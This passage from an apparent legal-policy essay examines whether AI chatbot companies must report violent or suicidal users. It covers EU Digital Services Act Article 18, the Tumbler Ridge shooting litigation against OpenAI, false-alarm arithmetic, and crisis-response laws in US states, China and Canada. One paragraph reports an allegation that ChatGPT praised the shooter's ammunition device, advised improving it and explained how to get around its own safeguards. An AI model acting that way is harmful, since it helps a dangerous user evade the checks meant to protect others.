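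Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a company to search for threats, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. But once a company is aware of a threat, a suspicion that a crime is likely may be enough to require a report, even if the user has set no date. A company whose worldwide policy is to report only imminent violence could therefore break EU law by following it.

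Article 18 also requires the company to inform the member state concerned, which can be where the crime may happen or where the suspect or victim lives or is located. If a user in Lyon threatens a colleague in Brussels, both France and Belgium are concerned. If the company can't identify a country with reasonable certainty, it must tell the police in the member state where it is established or has its legal representative, or Europol, the EU's police agency, or both. An Irish subsidiary runs OpenAI's European service, so in that case OpenAI would have to tell the Irish police, Europol or both. A report to the FBI, which was OpenAI's first step in the Brazilian and Florida cases, would not satisfy Article 18.

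Article 18 works less well when only the user or only the victim is in Europe. If a user in Lyon threatens someone in Montréal, the rule applies, and the company should tell the French authorities. But the rule doesn't require the company to tell the police in Québec, who are in the best position to protect the victim. It also doesn't cover a user who is only a danger to himself, unless a crime is involved.

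| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Whom to tell | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, therapist rule | Psychotherapists | A patient's serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim | The victim and the police | None; the victim or family can claim damages |
| Germany, Criminal Code § 138 | Anyone | Credible knowledge of a listed crime that is planned or under way | The authorities or the threatened person | 5 years or a fine |
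| France, Penal Code art. 434-1 | Anyone, except most close relatives and people bound by professional secrecy | Knowledge of a serious crime, while prevention or limitation is possible | The judicial or administrative authorities | 3 years and €45,000 |
| EU, Digital Services Act art. 18 | Hosting services | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | The authorities of the member state concerned | 6% of annual worldwide turnover |

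### Whether a chatbot is a hosting service

Article 18 applies to an AI company only if its assistant is a hosting service, meaning one that stores information its users provide, at their request. Social networks plainly qualify. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that generative models don't, because the model produces the text rather than the user.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, agree that the model's replies fall outside the definition but argue that users' prompts fall within it. Users write the prompts, and ChatGPT keeps them so that people can reopen and continue old conversations. The argument is weakest on the word "request", since someone who asks for a recipe hasn't obviously asked anybody to store the question, but Lorente and Gardhouse think an implied request is enough. Their case is clearer for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying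 users build from their own instructions and files and can share.

For Article 18, the prompts matter most because users normally make threats in them. OpenAI's practice also supports treating ChatGPT as a hosting service. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists the ChatGPT chat interface among the services it covers, separately from ChatGPT's search function. It also describes how the company reports notices under Article 16, a procedure the Act requires only of hosting services. This would make it harder to argue that Article 18 doesn't apply to private chats, though OpenAI doesn't concede in the letter that it does.

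The European Commission has not settled the question. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027 OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. But the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Being a search engine also doesn't make ChatGPT a hosting service, because the Act doesn't put search engines in any of its three categories of intermediary.

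ChatGPT is probably a hosting service for the conversations it stores. An assistant that runs on the user's phone and sends nothing to its maker almost certainly isn't, and the maker would not learn of the threat anyway. Regulators are still working out how to apply Article 18 even to ordinary platforms. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) explains that the Commission consulted on this between November 2025 and January 2026 to help national regulators supervise compliance.

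### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

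OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the user's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not identify the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required to refer her to the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

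O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. The company now accepts that there may be a risk of imminent violence even if a user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised a direct point of contact with the Canadian police.

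OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so it may have changed the rule before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention any review of accounts already banned under the old rule. Such a review would have taken much less work than monitoring everyone again, because staff had already identified those accounts.

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April, and 30 people who had been at the school during the shooting sued in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September plaintiffs also allege that the public relations and policy team overruled the investigators. OpenAI's chief strategy officer denied that public relations had played any part and called the claim that the head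 of that team was involved "absolutely false" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't establish that the company had a legal duty to do so.

British Columbia's government also sued. Its premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI leaving mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

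As of 5 December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. In a ruling about secrecy, a federal judge in California ordered on 3 December that most of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT become public on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs may show how serious the threats were, but won't show what the reviewers recommended. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

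### The arguments about OpenAI's duty

By November 2026 there were 41 lawsuits. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relied on *Tarasoff* in an October filing. He argued that ChatGPT had played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter, and that OpenAI therefore had to act on its reviewers' warnings.

OpenAI had earlier argued that British Columbia was the better place for the litigation. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss all the cases, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the California rule doesn't apply because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argued that the US First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as free speech, just as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

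OpenAI is right that it isn't a psychotherapist, but the 1976 decision rested on the special-relationship exception, which isn't limited to therapists. The plaintiffs' difficulty is showing that a chatbot company has such a relationship with its users. Moore had accepted Poddar as a patient and taken some responsibility for his care, whereas OpenAI offers a general-purpose product to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom use it for ordinary tasks. Evidence that the shooter used ChatGPT as a counsellor for months, and that OpenAI knew people used it this way, would help the plaintiffs.

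They also have a problem if the shooter never identified a school or a person, because *Thompson* suggests that a Californian court would then hesitate to impose a duty to warn. But a company that knows who the dangerous person is can warn the police without a named victim. In *Thompson*, officials could have warned only a whole neighbourhood, whereas OpenAI could have given the police the shooter's account and any details attached to it.

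The dispute over the reviewers' recommendation matters a great deal. If they concluded that the threat was credible, they resemble the therapists in *Tarasoff*, who predicted the killing and did not warn the victim. If they concluded that it wasn't, the plaintiffs must show that competent reviewers would have judged differently, which is hard because content review has no settled professional standards.

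The free-speech argument is weaker against the claim that OpenAI failed to warn. That claim is about the company not telling the police, and a court could uphold it without holding OpenAI liable for anything ChatGPT wrote. The argument matters more for the claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter. The magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had praised an ammunition device she had made, advised her on improving it, and explained how to get around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI helped to create the danger and did not only fail to warn of it.

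They would still have to show that a warning would have made a difference. The Canadian police might have visited her in June 2025, found no grounds to act and left, much as the Berkeley police released Poddar.

### False alarms among a billion users

In *Tarasoff* the court could accept some unnecessary warnings because a therapist has few patients and knows them well. An AI company has many users and doesn't know them well. Suppose it has a billion users and one in a million, or 1,000 people, are planning to kill someone. Suppose also that its detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be an extremely good result.

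The detector flags 990 dangerous users and misses ten. It also flags about a million harmless users, because 0.1% of almost a billion is a million. The chance that a flagged user is dangerous is therefore:

990 ÷ (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

Catching the last ten dangerous users would barely change the share of flags that are real. To raise that share, the company needs fewer false alarms. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million.

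Human review helps, but how much depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real threats and wrongly pass on 1% of the harmless conversations. The police would receive 891 real reports and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one report in twelve would be real. If the reviewers wrongly passed on only 0.1%, nearly half the reports would be real. Reading every flagged conversation once, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours, or a week's work for about 2,100 people.

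The psychiatrists in *Tarasoff* objected that predictions of violence were wrong more often than right. Even three false warnings for each real one would be far fewer than the detector's thousand. So the court's view that saving lives is worth the false warnings can justify a report after careful human review, but not sending every automated flag to the police.

A needless police report can also do more harm than a therapist's needless warning, which usually results in an awkward phone call. The report may bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a thriller.

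### Whether the law should require reports

Lior argues for a narrow duty that would begin once an automated system has flagged a conversation. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because people had also reviewed the conversations. A court would then apply ordinary negligence law and ask whether the company acted reasonably on what it knew, without having to decide whether the model was a defective product. She adds that chatbot companies have weaker duties of confidentiality than therapists, so a duty to disclose would conflict less with their other obligations.

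That last point is less persuasive than the rest. The law may protect conversations with a chatbot less than conversations with a therapist, but users may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a therapist. Weak legal protection makes these conversations easier to disclose without making disclosure less harmful to the user.

The Canadian law professor Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, opposes a broad duty to report. He fears it would push companies to watch their users more closely and expose innocent people to police investigations. The same reasoning could extend to emails, text messages and stored documents. He would start by requiring companies to publish their standards for telling the police, along with annual figures on how often they do so. If the standards proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones. He would judge OpenAI by its process and whether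 the company followed it.

The base-rate example supports Geist's worry about a broad duty. A company that stays silent about a real killer faces a lawsuit and bad publicity, but it seldom faces either for reporting a harmless user. If the law punishes only silence, a cautious company will lower its threshold for reporting, and most of the extra reports will concern people who were never going to hurt anyone.

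Publishing the standards would not be enough, though. OpenAI says it followed its own threshold in June 2025, which might largely clear it under Geist's test, even though the company later decided the threshold was too high. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at companies' safety systems are the ones who make money from them. The published figures are also incomplete. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests from governments and 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation, but gives no number for threats of violence that the company reported to the police. The later figure of just over 200 referrals in three months leaves out how many conversations reviewers considered but did not refer, which outsiders would need to judge the threshold.

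A narrow duty and a transparency rule would work better together than either would alone. The company would publish its threshold for referring cases and the number it referred and decided not to refer. It would be liable if its trained reviewers concluded that a user was likely to kill or seriously injure someone and it told nobody. Reviewers who made a careful but mistaken judgment would have the same protection that *Tarasoff* gave therapists. This would cover the clearest failures without giving companies a reason to report every violent fantasy.

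The main problem with this combination is that a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers. Lior expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance when there is clear evidence that serious harm can occur. But a court that did so would in effect require companies to read some of their users' conversations, which is the surveillance that Geist wants to prevent. A legislature could limit the intrusion by requiring human review only of the conversations that the detector scores as most dangerous. In the example above, reviewing the top 1% of flags would mean reading about 10,000 conversations instead of a million, but reviewers would miss every real threat that scored lower.

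## New laws on what chatbots must do in a crisis

Rescue and reporting laws usually bind only someone who knows about the danger, so a company that employs no reviewers can avoid most of them. Since late 2025, legislators have begun to address this with laws written for chatbots. The company must design its product to recognise a crisis, and the chatbot or the company must then respond in a specified way. New York and California require a referral to a crisis service. A Canadian bill would also require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation, and China requires the company to contact someone close to the user. None of the four expressly requires anyone to call the police or an ambulance.

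### Referral laws in the United States

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bans providing an "AI companion" without a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and expressions of self-harm. When it detects either, the chatbot must give a level 2 response by referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and penalties can reach $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

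An AI companion is a system that holds sustained, personal conversations and simulates a human relationship. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the exclusions include customer-service bots and systems used primarily for research or technical assistance. The word "primarily" makes it hard to tell whether a product like ChatGPT is excluded. Most people use ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, but lonely people also talk to it, and OpenAI could argue that those conversations are a small part of its use.

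The law is also vague about what triggers the duty. It doesn't explain what an "expression" of self-harm is or which efforts are "reasonable", according to commentary on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) mentions a test in which a user has lost his job and asks which bridges in New York are taller than 25 metres. A counsellor would probably take that question as a sign of suicidal thoughts, but the user hasn't stated any.

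The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It exempts bots used only as business tools, so a general-purpose assistant would be harder to exempt than in New York. The operator must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a hotline or crisis text line.

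Operators must also publish the details of the protocol. From July 2027, they must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many referrals they issued, without including personal information. The count will be hard to interpret, because a high number could mean that many users were in crisis or that the detector was too sensitive, and a low number could mean that the chatbot missed users in crisis.

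California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The operator must maintain a protocol, so one missed message might not be a violation if the protocol was sound. Even then, a family could bring an ordinary negligence claim, because the statute leaves duties under other laws in place.

Washington and Oregon signed similar laws a week apart in March 2026 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). Both take effect on 1 January 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The Rest of the West*). Washington's protocol must identify eating disorders as well as suicidal ideation (MultiState, *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*). Injured users in Washington can sue for actual damages, which a court may triple, subject to a $25,000 cap (Mondaq).

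Oregon requires operators to interrupt the conversation in real time when they detect suicidal ideation, which neither California nor Washington does, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Oregon also lets users claim statutory damages, a sum fixed by law, without proving the size of their loss. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warned that broad definitions like Washington's could cover companies that only want a friendly chatbot to build brand loyalty.

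MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* also lists Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Rhode Island among the states that had enacted companion chatbot laws by mid-2026. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that several of these laws let individuals sue, whereas earlier American AI laws mostly left enforcement to attorneys general. This matters to a company deciding how cautious to be, because an attorney general has limited staff, while thousands of users could each bring a claim.

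The New York and California duties cover only danger to the user. One New York bill, summarised in LegiPlex's *New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025), proposed a protocol that also covered possible physical harm to others, but the section now in force doesn't include that part. If a user in Buffalo describes a plan to shoot his colleagues, New York's companion law therefore doesn't require a crisis response.

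### China's duty to contact a guardian or emergency contact

China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like interactive AI on 27 December 2025. It issued the final Interim Measures with four other departments on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of conversation to provide sustained emotional interaction. Customer-service bots, question-answering tools and work assistants are outside the rules if they don't involve that kind of interaction.

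Article 13 has two stages, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. If the provider finds that a user's mood is swinging to extremes, the chatbot must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user is clearly in an extreme state that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide, the provider must intervene with help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, which is level 4. The second stage also applies to serious financial loss, so the provider might have to contact a user's family after the user sends their savings to a fraudster.

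The provider will have the sister's number because Article 12 requires it to ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact when they register. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature is optional, and the contact must accept the role. The Chinese approach reaches people who would never have set up such a feature, including many who need it most. But the user has less say, and the rules contain no exception for a teenager whose guardian is causing the distress. The "or" in "guardian or emergency contact" may let the provider choose someone other than the guardian, if it has another contact.

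The December draft also required escalation to human operators in cases of suicide or self-harm, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The final Article 13 doesn't include this requirement. A provider could apparently let software detect the danger and alert the family without human review, which is cheaper and faster but means that every false alarm reaches the family. Article 16 limits the harm a little by forbidding providers to give users' conversation data to third parties without consent or another legal basis, so the warning shouldn't include a transcript.

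Several government departments enforce the Measures. Where no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. A provider that refuses to comply, or whose violation is serious, faces an order to stop the service and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan. The maximum rises to 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, if the violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

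### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would cover chatbots that the public can use in Canada and that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support. Because the test is what the chatbot can do, a company couldn't avoid coverage by marketing its assistant as an office tool. The duties would apply to services whose user numbers exceed a threshold that regulations will set, and to smaller services that the government designates as a significant risk. *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, notes that nobody will know the exact scope until draft regulations appear.

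Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The operator must have measures that make the chatbot interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to crisis services. Those services must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user talk to a human.

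To meet these conditions, the operator would have to keep track of helplines' opening hours as well as their phone numbers, since a line that closes at 10 p.m. can't help someone who writes at 3 a.m. A link to another chatbot would not count. A suicide line is a poor fit for a man who says he is going to stab his brother, but the bill doesn't name an alternative.

The response falls between levels 2 and 3. The chatbot must stop and point the user to a human, but the operator doesn't have to employ counsellors or put the call through. The bill doesn't specify whether the chatbot may resume the conversation after giving the number. Letting it resume would be sensible, because the user may spend twenty minutes on hold.

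Section 51 leaves operators little room for judgment. Two neighbouring sections, on harmful content and harmful behaviour, require measures "adequate to mitigate the risk", but section 51 has no such qualification. Suicidal ideation includes the passing thoughts that some people live with for years, so someone who mentions them calmly while asking for help with a job application would still have the conversation interrupted. An operator whose system misses a message has a defence if it can show due diligence.

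Section 52 would require operators to take any further measures that regulations set for the same situations. Regulations might, for example, require operators to bring a trained person into the chat or message an emergency contact. Canada could therefore end up requiring a response above level 3 without another vote in Parliament.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the Act. The maximum penalty for a violation would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and each day a violation continues would count separately. Disobeying a Commission order would be an offence, with fines of up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. Users could complain to the Commission, but the bill doesn't give them a right to sue, as California's law does.

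The bill is still some way from becoming law. After debate in the House of Commons in October, it went to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). As of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument has been about banning under-16s from social media and the definition of hate speech, so section 51 may pass with little scrutiny.

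### Telling the police under Bill C-34

Section 58 of Bill C-34 requires each operator to submit a digital safety plan. The plan must include the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill doesn't itself order companies to tell the police about a dangerous user, and a company with no criteria could apparently say so and comply.

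Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator *should* notify the RCMP, what information to give and how. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignored them would have trouble justifying that in court after a shooting. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk is also a much lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required in 2025.

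Operators would also have to tell the Commission how many times they notified the police, which forces they notified and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances and anything that could harm an investigation, but it could still name the agencies, which OpenAI's own figures don't. Like those figures, the plan need not include the number of cases that reviewers considered and decided not to refer. This part of the plan also doesn't cover ambulance calls for suicidal users, because it deals only with danger to others.

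Users would get a way to flag a chatbot that failed to respond to a crisis. Reporting an AI malfunction to a regulator helps get the product fixed, usually without identifying a user, whereas reporting a person in danger gives police or emergency services the details of someone who needs help now.

### Whether the triggers require watching every conversation

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, objects that a company can find the conversations covered by section 51 only by monitoring every conversation. In the Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he predicts that users will avoid lawful discussion of subjects such as terrorism, crime and mental illness. He also expects companies to pass harmless conversations to the police because the penalties are so large.

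Neilson is right that the chatbot must check every conversation. Section 12 doesn't remove that duty. It says that nothing in the Act requires operators to search proactively for "harmful content", but that term covers only seven defined categories, such as terrorist content and content that induces a child to self-harm. An adult's message that she wants to die isn't in any of them. New York's law requires detection explicitly.

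A better reply is that a chatbot has to process every message anyway to answer it. Software can check for signs of a crisis at the same time, without anybody reading the message or any copy leaving the system. A telephone company checking for the same signs would have to listen to calls it has no other reason to hear. Neilson also suggests that the service would have to refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the RCMP. But Section 51 requires the chatbot to direct the user to those services, and the user decides whether to contact them.

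This reply is weaker on what happens after detection. Operators must keep the records needed to determine whether they are complying, and a company that may need to prove due diligence has a reason to store flagged conversations. Operators also have an incentive to err toward interrupting, because the Commission could fine them for failing to interrupt, but the chatbot provisions set no penalty for interrupting too often. Department of Justice Canada's review of the bill, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

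Two amendments would address much of the objection while keeping the duty. Under the social media part of the bill, operators don't have to adopt measures against harmful content if those measures would unreasonably limit users' expression. The part on chatbots could include the same exception for section 51. The bill could also let operators use test results and counts of referrals, like those California will collect, to prove compliance, which would give them less reason to keep users' conversations.

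### What connects a company to each law

These laws apply regardless of where the company is established. California's applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available "to a user in the state". New York's applies to anyone who provides an AI companion to a user. For Canada's Bill C-34 to apply, the chatbot must be publicly accessible in Canada, so a company in Dublin with no Canadian office could be covered because its app works in Toronto.

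The Canadian wording may reach further than its drafters intended. Section 51 protects "a user of the service", while other sections of the bill refer specifically to persons in Canada. Read literally, section 51 would require an interruption for a user in Texas if the same app were available in Canada. A court would probably reject that reading because the Act's stated purposes mainly concern people in Canada, but an amendment could easily settle the question.

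Lawyers disagree about whether the Chinese rules cover foreign companies. The Measures apply to services offered to the public within China. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, thought that the same phrase in the draft could cover a service offered into China from abroad. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers it unlikely that the Measures cover such a service, because China's earlier regulation on generative AI expressly covers foreign providers and the Measures don't. Latham & Watkins' argument is the stronger one. The Measures could still affect a foreign provider through app stores, which must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment before listing it.

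The duties fall on the deployer because it offers the chatbot to users. A developer that only rents out its model is not directly responsible under the Californian or Canadian definitions. In practice, a small deployer will depend on the developer's model to recognise a crisis, and the two will have to agree in their contract who pays if the model misses one.

| Level | Law | Status | Trigger | Required response | Enforcement and maximum penalty |
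|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | New York, General Business Law § 1701 | In force since November 2025 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Attorney general; $15,000 a day |
| 2 | California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service | Injured people; actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| 2 | Washington, HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | Suicidal ideation or eating disorders | Follow a referral protocol | Injured people; actual damages, tripled up to a cap |
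| Between 2 and 3 | Oregon, SB 1546 | In force from January 2027 | Suicidal ideation | Interrupt in real time | Injured people; statutory damages |
| Between 2 and 3 | Canada, Bill C-34 s. 51 | In committee | Suicidal ideation, or an intention to self-harm or seriously harm someone | Interrupt and direct the user to a human-staffed service that is open | Digital Safety Commission; C$10 million or 3% of revenue |
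| 4 | China, Interim Measures art. 13 | In force since July 2026 | Clear danger to life or health, or serious financial loss | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Government departments; 200,000 yuan and an order to stop the service |

China's law requires the highest level of response but has the smallest fine. Its maximum of about $30,000 equals two days of New York's penalty. For a large company, an order to stop the service is a bigger threat than the fine.

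### Emergencies outside the triggers

Most of these duties begin when a user expresses something, but people in trouble often reveal it gradually. Peart and colleagues tested six models in more than 7,400 conversations about everyday tasks. The simulated user dropped five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, in a single message or spread over the conversation. Three mental health support workers had defined a good response beforehand. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the hints came together, and in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68–97% and 59–87%.

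Those failures wouldn't necessarily break any of the laws. A company could comply with New York's or California's statute and still miss most of the people in the study, because the researchers chose hints that individually fell short of a crisis. A user who mentions poor sleep and skipped meals, for example, hasn't expressed suicidal ideation.

The laws also leave out many emergencies that a user states plainly. A woman who writes that her husband is coming up the stairs with a knife has expressed no wish to harm herself or anyone else, so section 51 and the New York and California duties don't apply. Nor do they apply to a man who writes that he has crushing chest pain. China's wording is broader and might cover both cases, because it refers to extreme states that threaten life or health and gives suicide and self-harm only as examples. But it applies only to services that offer emotional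 interaction.

The student in Texas whose friend in Lyon has taken an overdose gets no help from these laws either. Even at home in Montréal, with Bill C-34 in force, she wouldn't trigger section 51, because her suicidal friend isn't the one using the chatbot.

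## Following the law of the place where the user is

A company could have its assistant follow the law of whatever country, state or province the user is in. Most of the new chatbot statutes already apply by the user's location. The argument for doing the same in every emergency has four premises:

1. Help comes from nearby. Ambulances, police forces and most crisis lines serve one area.
2. People are entitled to the rules of the community they are in.
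3. The assistant can know where its users are.
4. Local rules protect the person in danger.

### Local help and local rules

Emergency help is local, so the American 988 number is of no use to a suicidal person in London. Safety information is an exception, since the advice to leave a flat that smells of gas is the same in every country.

But an assistant can use local facts, such as the emergency number, without adopting the local law on rescue. If a man in Houston is having a stroke, the assistant can tell him to call 911, even though Texas doesn't oblige a stranger to call for him.

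The case for following local rules rests on their legitimacy. France's parliament decided that people must help each other, and a Californian company that ignored this would be putting its own preferences above those of French voters. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building AI systems that comply with the law, makes a similar argument. Democratic laws ideally come from public, accountable procedures, whereas AI companies mostly write their models' rules themselves. Under one approach the survey describes, an AI system would obey the rules that would bind a human in its position, whether or not those rules legally apply to it. An assistant used in Lyon would then act as though France's duty-to-rescue law applied to it.

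Kolt and colleagues have in mind legitimate institutions in democratic societies, so their argument gives no reason to follow a junta's decree. It also matters little where local law requires nothing. Texas doesn't forbid an assistant to help, so a company can legally give a Texan the same help as a Parisian. The user's location changes the right response only if local law requires more than the assistant would otherwise do, or forbids or punishes help.

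### Rome II and failures to act

The main legal support for using local law is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II. Courts in every EU country except Denmark use it to choose the governing law for civil claims that don't arise from a contract, such as a family's claim over a death. It doesn't cover criminal prosecutions, and an American court would use its own rules.

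Under Article 4, the governing law is that of the country where the damage occurs, wherever the event that caused it took place. For a personal injury, that is the country where the person was injured. Suppose a woman in Lyon dies after an app run from Dublin gives no useful answer to her plea for help. French law governs the claim, even if the servers, reviewers and directors were all outside France, and it determines whether the company is liable and for how much.

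This rule suits omissions, because it is hard to say where an omission happened. The woman's message may have passed through three countries, and nobody helped her in any of them, but her death happened in only one country.

If the company and the victim both habitually reside in the same country, that country's law applies instead. So if the woman was an Irish tourist and the company was Irish, Irish law would apply. A court may also apply the law of a country that has a manifestly closer connection with the case, for instance through a contract between the parties. A company might argue that its terms of service create such a connection because they specify Californian law. That argument should fail against an ordinary user, because Article 14 allows the parties to choose the law for these claims in advance only if they are all pursuing a commercial activity and negotiated the choice freely.

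Article 17 requires the court to take account of the rules of safety and conduct in force at the place and time of the event giving rise to the liability, so the company can still point to the rules that applied where it acted. For example, if an Irish driver injures an Irish pedestrian in France, Irish law governs the compensation, but the court takes account of the French speed limit when judging the driving.

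Rome II doesn't specify where the event giving rise to liability takes place when that event is a failure to act. It could be Dublin, where a reviewer should have picked up the phone, or Lyon, where help should have arrived. If the court chose Dublin, the company would point out that Ireland imposes no general duty to rescue, but that argument would probably fail. Article 17 makes local rules a matter of fact to consider "in so far as is appropriate", so French law would still govern. No Irish safety rule stopped the reviewer from calling, either. The company would have a better argument if an Irish privacy rule had forbidden the reviewer to give out the woman's address.

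Rome II excludes claims over violations of privacy, so different laws may govern a company's failure to report a danger and its mistaken report of one. If the company stays silent and the user dies, Article 4 determines which country's law applies. If the company sends the police to a user who was never in danger and she sues over the disclosure, each country's own choice-of-law rules apply instead.

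Article 4 applies the law of the place where the injury happens, so it also doesn't quite support following the law of the place where the *user* is. The two places are the same when the user is the one in danger, but they differ when the student in Texas writes about her friend in Lyon. A French court would apply French law to the friend's death. A better argument from location would use the law of the place where the person in danger is.

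### Finding out where the user is

Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could work out the relevant jurisdiction from real-time geolocation, information about the user or deployer, and legal agreements. These sources provide different kinds of information, and all of them can be misleading.

| Source | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The country of the internet connection | A masked or roaming connection can appear to be in another country |
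| Phone's satellite location | Where the phone is, usually to within metres | Many users refuse permission, and the person in danger may be elsewhere |
| Account data, such as a billing address | Where the user lived when signing up | The user may have moved or be travelling |
| Terms of service | Which law the company would like to apply | They contain no evidence of where anybody is |
| The conversation | Where the user describes the danger | The user may be vague, joking or writing fiction |

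If OpenAI got the country wrong for even 1% of the estimated 1.2 million weekly users whose chats show signs of suicidal planning, 12,000 people a week could receive a crisis line number that doesn't work.

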